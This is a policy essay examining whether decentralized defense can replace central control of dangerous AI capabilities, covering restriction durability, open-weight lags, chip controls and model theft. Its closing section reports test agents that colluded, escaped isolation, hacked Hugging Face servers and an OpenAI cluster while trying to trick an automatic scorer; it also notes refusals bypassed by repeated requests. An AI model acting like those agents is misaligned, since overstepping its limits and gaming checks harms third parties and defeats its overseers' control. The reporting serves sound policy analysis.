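# Can decentralized defense replace central control of dangerous AI capabilities?

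## The claim and what it would have to replace

Artificial intelligence is a dual-use technology. A model that finds software flaws for an engineer to repair can find the same flaws for an intruder, and there are similar worries about biology and political persuasion. People who fear AI-enabled attacks have proposed two broad responses. Under central control, a government, an international body or a few companies limit who may build, hold or use powerful AI. Under decentralized defense, many separate parties build and run protection for the things they own or use, and no authority decides who may have the technology. For example, a software firm checks its code before release, or a school filters its air.

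Most societies already use both defense and control. The dispute is over whether defense could replace control. The best-known case for relying on defense comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who calls his program d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not find the right direction. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, described the core idea as building technologies that favor defense over offense without giving more power to central authorities. He links these two aims because he thinks decentralized and democratic societies thrive when defense is easy, and he expects a period of war followed by rule by the strongest when it is hard.

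### Three forms of central control

Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. Its tools include export controls, secrecy about a model's trained parameters (its weights) and identity checks on customers. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are hard to control this way because the developer cannot recall the copies. In mid-2026 the United States government applied this kind of control to AI models themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #175* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, called the system "fully ad hoc". He wrote that officials had shown they might put export controls on a model or order one offline at 90 minutes' notice, and he thought they had acted on a misunderstanding.

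Licensing controls developers by requiring them to get a regulator's permission to operate. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in 2026, includes a licensing scheme. On a first reading of the bill, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that the full licensing rules would cover only companies with very large revenues and AI spending, and that the bill would also create an emergency shutdown authority. Critics objected that the regulator could later change the thresholds to cover open-weight developers. Mowshowitz answered that no law can let anyone publish any open model under any circumstances and also stop catastrophic misuse. Someone who believes in decentralized defense can accept his point and still oppose the bill, because they would leave it to the targets to stop the misuse.

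The strongest models need many specialized chips, so a monopoly on computing power would let its holder decide who trains and runs those models. The holder might be one country or a group of states acting under a treaty. As an example of the first, Buterin cites a proposal by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to sign an agreement limiting its machines.

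Two other current proposals would let a few actors set the pace of AI development without necessarily giving anyone a monopoly on chips. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international slowdown deal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that a domestic slowdown would not be enough, because making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The essayist Scott Alexander also prefers a global pause but wants a fallback, which he calls Plan C in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). If there is no global pause, the companies that take the danger seriously would get as far ahead as they can, pause together when they are close to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), use their lead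 to do safety research, and release their system just before less careful rivals catch up.

### The argument in five steps

Buterin's essays yield an argument against relying on any of these arrangements:

1. Restrictions on a fixed capability, meaning a set level of ability such as helping a novice mount a given attack, do not last.
2. The controlling centre is itself a danger.
3. Protecting targets can make harm tolerable even when there are many capable actors, that is, people or groups able to carry out the attack, whether or not they wish to.
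4. That protection needs no new central power.
5. So defense can replace control.

The word "fixed" matters in step 1. A government might be able to keep whichever model is currently best out of most hands indefinitely, but keeping one particular ability out of most hands is harder because chips get cheaper and methods improve. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier, a rule of thumb he offers without data. He also grants that nuclear nonproliferation has succeeded so far, though he does not think such strategies can work forever.

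He uses Covid to illustrate the danger of central control. He writes that research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Only the first example depends on a disputed account of the pandemic's origin. He adds that militaries are the most likely cause of an AI disaster, and that governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

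Buterin's fullest illustration of step 3 concerns airborne disease. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he supposes that better air cuts transmission fourfold, that immediate testing and quarantine cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to people's immune systems cuts it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, each would now infect about 0.83, so the outbreak would shrink. Even the strongest layer, better air, would leave 3.75 new infections per case on its own. But the factors are Buterin's guesses, and multiplying them assumes that nearly everyone has all three protections and that each layer stops its full share of what the others let through.

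"Tolerable" is also a harder standard to meet in some settings than in others. A bank can absorb frequent small losses from fraud, but a single failure to stop an engineered pandemic may cause intolerable harm.

Step 4 rules out new central power but leaves existing courts, local police and city budgets alone. Buterin makes local control of physical security a condition of success, so the authorities that run it, human or AI, must not all be under the same control. A city that buys air filters for its schools therefore still counts as decentralized defense.

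Even if all four premises are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion. Under step 3, protection *can* make harm tolerable, but the step doesn't specify when it will. Suppose a capability would reach everyone one year after it first appears, restrictions would extend this to three years, and adequate defenses will take four. Society would then be exposed for one year with restrictions, rather than three years without them. The restrictions eventually fail, as expected under step 1, but they still shorten the exposure by two years. (The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer.) Step 2 has a similar gap, because the danger a centre creates must be weighed against the harm it prevents, and the size of both depends on the threat and on the centre.

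### Three senses of "replace"

How much these gaps matter depends on what "replace" means. It could mean that defense replaces control entirely, so that limits on who may have powerful AI are never needed. That requires defenses good enough for every threat from the day the capability spreads, so one clear counterexample refutes it. It could also mean that defense replaces control for some threats, in which case we have to work out which ones. Or it could mean that defense takes over after a period of restriction. Then the defenses have to be ready before the restriction stops working, and whoever imposed it has to be willing to lift it.

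Among recent writers, Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, comes closest to claiming that defense can fully replace control. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that broad access is the best way to equip defenders. But he says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction. His preference for many AIs over few therefore depends on how bad he thinks the worst case is, and people who judge the worst case differently have no reason to go as far as he does.

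### What Buterin would accept

Buterin does not claim that decentralized defense can entirely replace central control either. The criticism of his 2023 essay that he found most compelling came from the AI safety community. These critics argued that if powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defenses, and society must also slow down the dangerous work. He responded by asking which rules he would support if the risk were high and the timeline perhaps five years.

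He starts with legal liability, which lets people be sued for damage they cause with AI. He would put it mainly on users, who decide what the AI does. Because some users could never pay for a catastrophe, he would extend it to companies that develop AI or offer it as a service, and he suggests it might also cover the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. Liability fits d/acc well because courts act after the harm, so nobody has to decide in advance who may have a model, and because the prospect of paying gives many separate parties a reason to improve their own security. It also avoids a fault he saw in SB-1047, a California bill that identified powerful models by training cost, with a threshold of $100 million for new ones. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

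If he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. This is the "soft pause". Governments could prepare for it by requiring owners to register AI hardware and by verifying where the hardware is. Buterin also sketches a more automatic design:

- Manufacturers put a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, and leave consumer devices alone.
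- Once a week, the chip checks for fresh digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
- If all three signatures are there, the hardware runs for another week. If any is missing, it stops.
- The signatures name no particular device, so the set that keeps one machine running keeps every machine running.

The last feature addresses his worry that a government could quietly exempt its army from an ordinary legal shutdown, because the signatories have no practical way to keep one customer's machines on while shutting off the rest. The plan also deliberately leaves 1 to 10% of computing power untouched, so that the authorities don't have to put spy chips in laptops or coerce small countries. Buterin thinks that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could still decide whether a runaway AI wins a fast-moving contest with the humans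 trying to stop it.

This proposal is a sketch, and it is awkward for an advocate of decentralization. The hardware needs signatures from all three bodies, so any one of them could halt the world's industrial AI by withholding its signature. That is central control of computing power, even if it treats every user alike. Buterin defends the proposal partly because of this equal treatment. He objects to export controls because they rest on trusting one's own side and not the other, and says that if limits are necessary, they should bind everyone equally.

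He calls both liability and the soft pause temporary stopgaps, for the reason in step 1. The pause applies to large installations, and within about five years the same work will probably fit on a laptop that needs no weekly signature to run. The pause would give one or two years to build defenses, and he thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth far more than a year of complacency. So he wants defense to take over after a period of restriction, and he would hold that restriction in reserve for an emergency.

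Buterin has kept to this position. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty, and he favored a treaty on the most advanced hardware. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI Data Centres* (Basu, 2026) reported that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI data centers, Buterin replied that the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99% would be better than a complete stop.

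In October 2026, Buterin praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced offensive cyber skills out of the training data of its Kimi 3.1 model, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad global* (2026). He is much less troubled by limits on what a model can do than by limits on who may use it. A developer that withholds an ability from all its users doesn't privilege some users over others, but it also withholds the ability from defenders.

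Buterin objects to Plan C on similar grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that the plan is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who are sure of their own goodness speed up to get ahead of everyone else. He says he has only medium confidence in this.

### Sheep, wolves and murderers

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin wants defense technology to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. He is answering *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one ending, kills nearly everyone. Hunting every wolf would take a dominant power that watches everybody. Without such a power, he argues, the hunt is unworkable, because each state's attempt at it alarms the others. A powerful AI could also seize the surveillance systems and use them to attack. Buterin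 still leaves some role for hunting, since he asks only for "a larger share" of defense to come from making the world less vulnerable.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that armor is preferable where there is a choice. Sometimes there is none. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, he pointed out, because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible, and he would decide case by case. For superintelligence he thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned, meaning that they reliably act on good values. (Takeover by a misaligned AI is a different problem from attacks by people, and he regards defense as much weaker against it.)

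The two men agree more than the image suggests. Kokotajlo also worries about building a single AI hegemon, and he accepts that hostility to open-source AI has its own risks. Both say that longer timelines leave more room for defense. They disagree about what to do if attack generally beats defense, as Kokotajlo believes it does with AI. He wants international coordination to govern the development of advanced AI, and thinks this could work even if attack has the advantage.

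In the same discussion, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished what defenders can build from what they do build. If defensive AI naturally keeps pace with harmful AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots have fed? One missing product proves little about defense in general, but it counts against the assumption that protection appears by itself once the technology for it exists.

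The comparison with murder shows that armor is sometimes too burdensome, but it supports central control less than it may appear to. Police arrest people who have killed, without deciding who may own a kitchen knife. This is tolerable because one murderer usually kills few people before being arrested. If a single attack could kill millions, an arrest afterwards would be nearly useless. The targets would have to withstand the attack, or someone would have to stop the attacker beforehand by watching people or limiting what they can get.

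## How long restrictions on a dangerous capability can last

Restricting attackers' access to a dangerous capability helps only while the restriction holds. The main advocates of restriction mostly accept that restrictions on a fixed capability do not last. The dispute is over whether restrictions last for months or years, and what the delay is worth.

### The plan for keeping AI from terrorists

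*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for restriction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rival superpowers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They consider terrorist groups and small pariah states less predictable, so they propose a three-part plan to restrict what such groups and states can get, as governments already do with enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

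Compute security would require anyone selling high-end AI chips to have a license naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centers, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. A chip could also work out roughly where it is from signal delays and switch itself off if it crossed a border without permission. Controls would start with chips because inspectors can count them, unlike algorithms. Computing power also largely determines what a model can do, with a reported correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its benchmark performance.

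Information security protects model weights and research ideas. Its goal is limited to stopping well-funded terrorists and insiders who would leak a model on principle. Companies probably can't keep out a superpower's spies without years of extreme effort and the loss of many foreign researchers.

AI security, the third part, limits what customers can do with a model that runs on its developer's servers. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check identities so that a vetted virologist can ask questions that an anonymous user cannot. The paper reports that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got around the safeguards. It proposes enforcing this part through liability, as Buterin would, rather than licensing, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to follow it.

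The plan leaves rival superpowers free to build capable models, and if a company in one of them publishes its model's weights, a terrorist can download them without smuggling a chip or breaking into a server. The paper says that publication may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival state, and proposes an international agreement against releasing the weights of models above certain thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. The plan therefore depends on the consent of every country with a company able to build such a model. The paper also concedes that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" to malicious use, and says it is valuable because it gives society time to become more resilient.

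### Fixed and frontier targets

Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why a restriction on a dangerous capability cannot be permanent. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but once a developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. A policy can target either the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at the time, or a fixed capability. Regulators can find frontier systems by looking for the largest computing clusters. To restrict a fixed capability, they have to watch more people and smaller machines every year, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

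Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack, even if much better models exist. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments would start by tracking enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

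Toner's alternative is to treat the period before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer and use it to prepare. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the danger, which may be before any model poses it. It can be lengthened by restrictions that delay the spread or by testing that gives earlier warning. If people foresaw a danger six months before the first model posed it, and the capability took another six months to spread, defenders would have a year. Toner supports limited restrictions for this purpose, including the present practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents catch up.

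She thinks Hendrycks and his co-authors want indefinite restriction, but given their concession about permanence, the two sides are closer than her title suggests. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to spend on restriction and how intrusive it can become before governments give it up.

Toner also admits that the buffer might be too short. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The capability would then spread almost as soon as it appeared, and no restriction on new models would help.

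### How fast the cost falls

Suppose a capability first costs $100 million to train. If the cost falls by the same factor *r* every year, it reaches $1 million after ln(100)/ln(*r*) years. The table gives this time for three rates. The dollar figures are illustrative.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years until $10 million | Years until $1 million | Years until $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
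| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The threefold yearly gain from better algorithms is a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which also puts the yearly gain in computing power per dollar at about 1.3-fold. Together, these gains make the cost fall 3.9-fold a year, which shortens the time for it to reach $1 million from 4.2 years to 3.4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates of the algorithmic gain, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that range from roughly threefold to fourfold a year.

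Sixfold a year is a middle estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some of these estimates almost tenfold. The underlying data are also thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much models improve each year on a fixed training budget, and its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

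The sixteenfold rate is the median in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It measures how quickly later developers can reproduce a level that someone else has already reached, which is what matters for a fixed capability. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* forecasts a rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Over that interval, the wait for a $1 million model could range from ten months to more than six and a half years. A critic in the paper's discussion found a 16- to 26-fold yearly drop in the cost of a given benchmark score reasonable, if slightly high, but thought it overstated the progress in algorithms. One reason is that developers may tune later models to the benchmarks.

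Costs may also fall more slowly for small developers. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the MIT FutureTech group, attributes most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency to innovations that save more as training runs get larger. A group with $1 million to spend would probably benefit less from them than a frontier company does.

This arithmetic suggests that a small group could afford to train the model itself after a few years, give or take a factor of two or more. But most attackers would never need to, because once one developer catches up and publishes the weights, everyone else can skip the cost of training. The delay that matters is therefore the time until the first capable developer is willing to publish, which recent measurements put at months.

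### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measured the general lag in May 2026. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model has to score higher than the older model rather than come within the margin of error. Epoch's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

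These figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimize for the public ones, and that leading companies sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

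A general score is weak evidence of whether a model can help with an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills directly in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports its results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released just under seven months before it. The simulation had no active defenders. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be shrinking.

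A newer measurement makes that less certain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on Epoch's cyber index was Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two organizations use different tests, so the higher number doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Still, half a year summarizes the cyber evidence better than four months.

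Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows why overall scores are a poor guide to danger. Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, K3 rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on offensive hacking, it was far behind the leading American models, though it was the best open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

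All of these studies measure how long ago the frontier was where open models are now. A defender wants to know how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the two lags and notes that estimating the second requires a forecast based on guesses about computing power and talent. The two lags will differ if the frontier has just jumped. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever, from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it says its measured lag cannot predict whether open models will repeat them.

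For some attacks, open models' lag behind the frontier already no longer matters. In late October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. By August 2025, Epoch had also found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards were matching frontier performance within a year, so restrictions that depend on monitoring large data centers can't cover them.

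None of this work includes a comparable figure for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. The lag in biology might be longer or shorter. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the premise, because an engineered pandemic is the standard example of a single failure that society could not tolerate.

### How a capability spreads

Thieves can copy a model's weights, but a capability can spread without any theft.

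Other developers can work out how to build a restricted capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several rivals followed within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Knowing that something is possible persuades others to try it. But a copier needs time to discover which methods work and then perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders move ahead in the meantime. Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power when a developer is trying to keep up with the frontier. It is much easier for a developer to reach last year's level.

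The developer who catches up may then publish the weights. That depends on a few companies, whose policies change. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, while Alibaba has recently leaned toward closed releases and Meta has wavered. Publication also undoes the model safeguards in the Hendrycks plan because, as AISI points out, users of an open-weight model can remove them and run the model where nobody can monitor its use. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek's V4-Pro by repeating the request. The developer can still leave a capability out before publishing, as Moonshot did with offensive cyber skills in Kimi 3.1.

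Developers can catch up faster through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch estimates, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broad ability several-fold, and by much more if the developer wants only a narrow skill. The larger saving matters because a dangerous capability may be narrow. Distillation has limits, since small models absorb less and a developer still needs its own large-scale trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning. Companies can also make distillation harder by offering their best models only to selected customers.

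Sources disagree about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that it played a fairly small role at most, and that Moonshot succeeded mainly by doing well what every developer knows how to do. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much worse at hacking than its other scores would imply. If Interconnects is right, blocking distillation would only slightly delay the spread of dangerous capabilities.

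Chip smuggling gets around export controls. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to Epoch's April 2026 analysis, Chinese companies could keep adding computing power through smuggling or by renting it from cloud providers. Neither source gives a figure for how many chips get through. Smuggling helps companies that want to train large models, but a terrorist running a published model on a handful of chips has little need for it. Stricter enforcement would therefore slow the spread of dangerous capabilities mainly by slowing the companies that might publish models with those capabilities.

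### What uranium provides and chips do not

Nuclear weapons have spread to few countries, and restriction is a large part of the reason. Even with full instructions, nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. The states that can supply them have been able to act as a cartel, giving others access for power stations and refusing it for weapons.

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, and they offer a good deal of control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. A frontier training cluster is hard to hide because it may contain hundreds of thousands of these chips. Chips also have an advantage over uranium, because their makers can design them to report their location and to stop working without a valid signature.

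The comparison with uranium fails because each new bomb needs more uranium, whereas a developer needs the large cluster only once, to train the model. The trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it without limit and run it on far less hardware than training required. Control over chips is therefore much weaker after someone has published a model than before it was trained.

The computing power needed to reach a given capability also falls over time. If better algorithms cut it threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitors must cover more and more hardware, or cover a great deal from the start. The dominance of today's chipmakers is also probably temporary, because export controls give China a strong reason to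 develop its own chips.

AI controls would also affect far more people than nuclear controls do. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so few people notice the rules on uranium. Businesses of every kind use AI, and a regime that kept restricting a given capability once it became possible on ordinary computers would affect most of them.

AI Frontiers adds that even the oldest nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, while AI's value rises gradually with its performance. This is true of military and economic competition but less true of terrorism. An old model that can help with a given attack remains just as dangerous after better ones appear, as an old bomb does, and it can be copied as easily as other software.

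### Which current rules can stop a release

Rules on testing, audit and disclosure give an authority information but, unlike licensing, let the developer go ahead without its approval. They don't directly restrict who gets a capability, although a bad test result may lead a company to wait.

In 2026, the United States required a license to export advanced chips to some destinations. For models, the ad hoc system that Mowshowitz described amounted to case-by-case permission without settled criteria. The FRONTIER Act would create a regular licensing system, but Congress has not passed it.

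The White House has also set up a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, without licensing them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework reportedly did not cover open-weight models at first. If so, the review left out the models that nobody could recall after release, while covering models that their developers could still modify or withdraw.

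Government institutes test open-weight models, but testing that begins after the weights are published cannot delay access to a dangerous capability. After GLM-5.2's weights were public, CAISI concluded that it was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but well behind the strongest closed American models. This helped defenders by showing them what attackers could now use.

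### The single chokepoint and the value of a delay

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. The damage would then be worse if governments had relied on nonproliferation and neglected other protection.

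Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the restrictions to grow. Export controls on chips don't stop people from downloading open-weight models or paying for access to closed ones. To keep a dangerous capability out of reach, a government would have to restrict those too, and would end up licensing releases and deciding which research people may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who supports strong restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. They recall that the United States once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

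The history of encryption is weaker evidence than those who cite it suggest. Encryption mainly protects its users, and a criminal can't use an unbreakable code to kill a city's population. The worry that restrictions are brittle is stronger, but it applies to relying on restrictions alone. A government can also fund defenses while limiting access, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want both.

Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They estimate that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, and conclude that building resilience is the urgent task. But a few months can help a lot if defenders have a fix ready to install, as a browser maker might, and hardly at all if they have to replace equipment that takes years to build, as a power grid operator might.

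Toner's distinction suggests a different reply, which is to limit the frontier. She thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of groups that can build the largest clusters. She is also open to putting verification features in chips to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI, though she doubts they would stop terrorists. Epoch's finding that computing power largely decides who can compete at the frontier also supports this approach. Premise 1 is about fixed capabilities, so even if it is true, it is not an objection to limiting the frontier.

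A limit on frontier AI models would delay the first appearance of new dangerous capabilities, and therefore their spread. It would not stop existing capabilities from getting cheaper, and it comes too late to contain the hacking skills of GLM-5.3, a model anyone can already download.

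## The controlling centre as a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part of a system with no backup, so everything that depends on it fails if it fails. Central control of frontier AI would leave the most capable models in a few hands. Premise 2 of the argument for decentralized defense is that the controlling centre is itself a danger.

A controlling centre can fail through theft, accident, capture or abuse. In theft, someone copies or uses the model without permission. In an accident, the model does harm that nobody ordered. In capture, a faction takes over the company or agency that holds the model. In abuse, the people who lawfully control the model misuse their authority. Having more holders makes some of these failures less likely and others more likely.

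### Theft

Specialists grade the security of model weights on a five-level scale by the strongest attacker it should stop, from amateurs at the bottom to the best-equipped states at the top. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the reviews placed both companies at or just below level three, and the Financial Times called their systems highly vulnerable to state hackers. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected this kind of weakness, so their plan aims only to stop terrorists and insiders.

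Reuters' sources say in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many unrelated projects, because most of the code sat in one shared store. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached that store. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI says that the shared store does not contain model weights and that it keeps its most sensitive work under stricter controls. Reuters does not report that anyone took model weights in these incidents.

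A thief may need only access to a model, not its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies so that they could repair their software before a wider release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private online chat had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web, but Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access.

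Rivals can also copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. OpenAI says in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that it has made its model's private reasoning, which is valuable for distillation, much harder to get. In its own tests, simulated attacks recovered this reasoning 54% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. But rivals can still train on the answers that every customer sees.

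### Accident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents, copies of a model acting on their own, were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. They found ways to work together and reach the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

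OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem not to have wanted to damage Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they were looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make.

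OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who handled it did not know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) summarized OpenAI's technical report as an account of warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company traced the attack to its agents the next day.

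The tests also lacked safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. The company later found that its usual instructions and software for ChatGPT could cut the agents' tendency to compromise computer systems more than 100-fold in the same kind of test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own figures, from tests it ran when it already knew what to look for. OpenAI concluded that isolated computers alone could not contain its most capable models, and by November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

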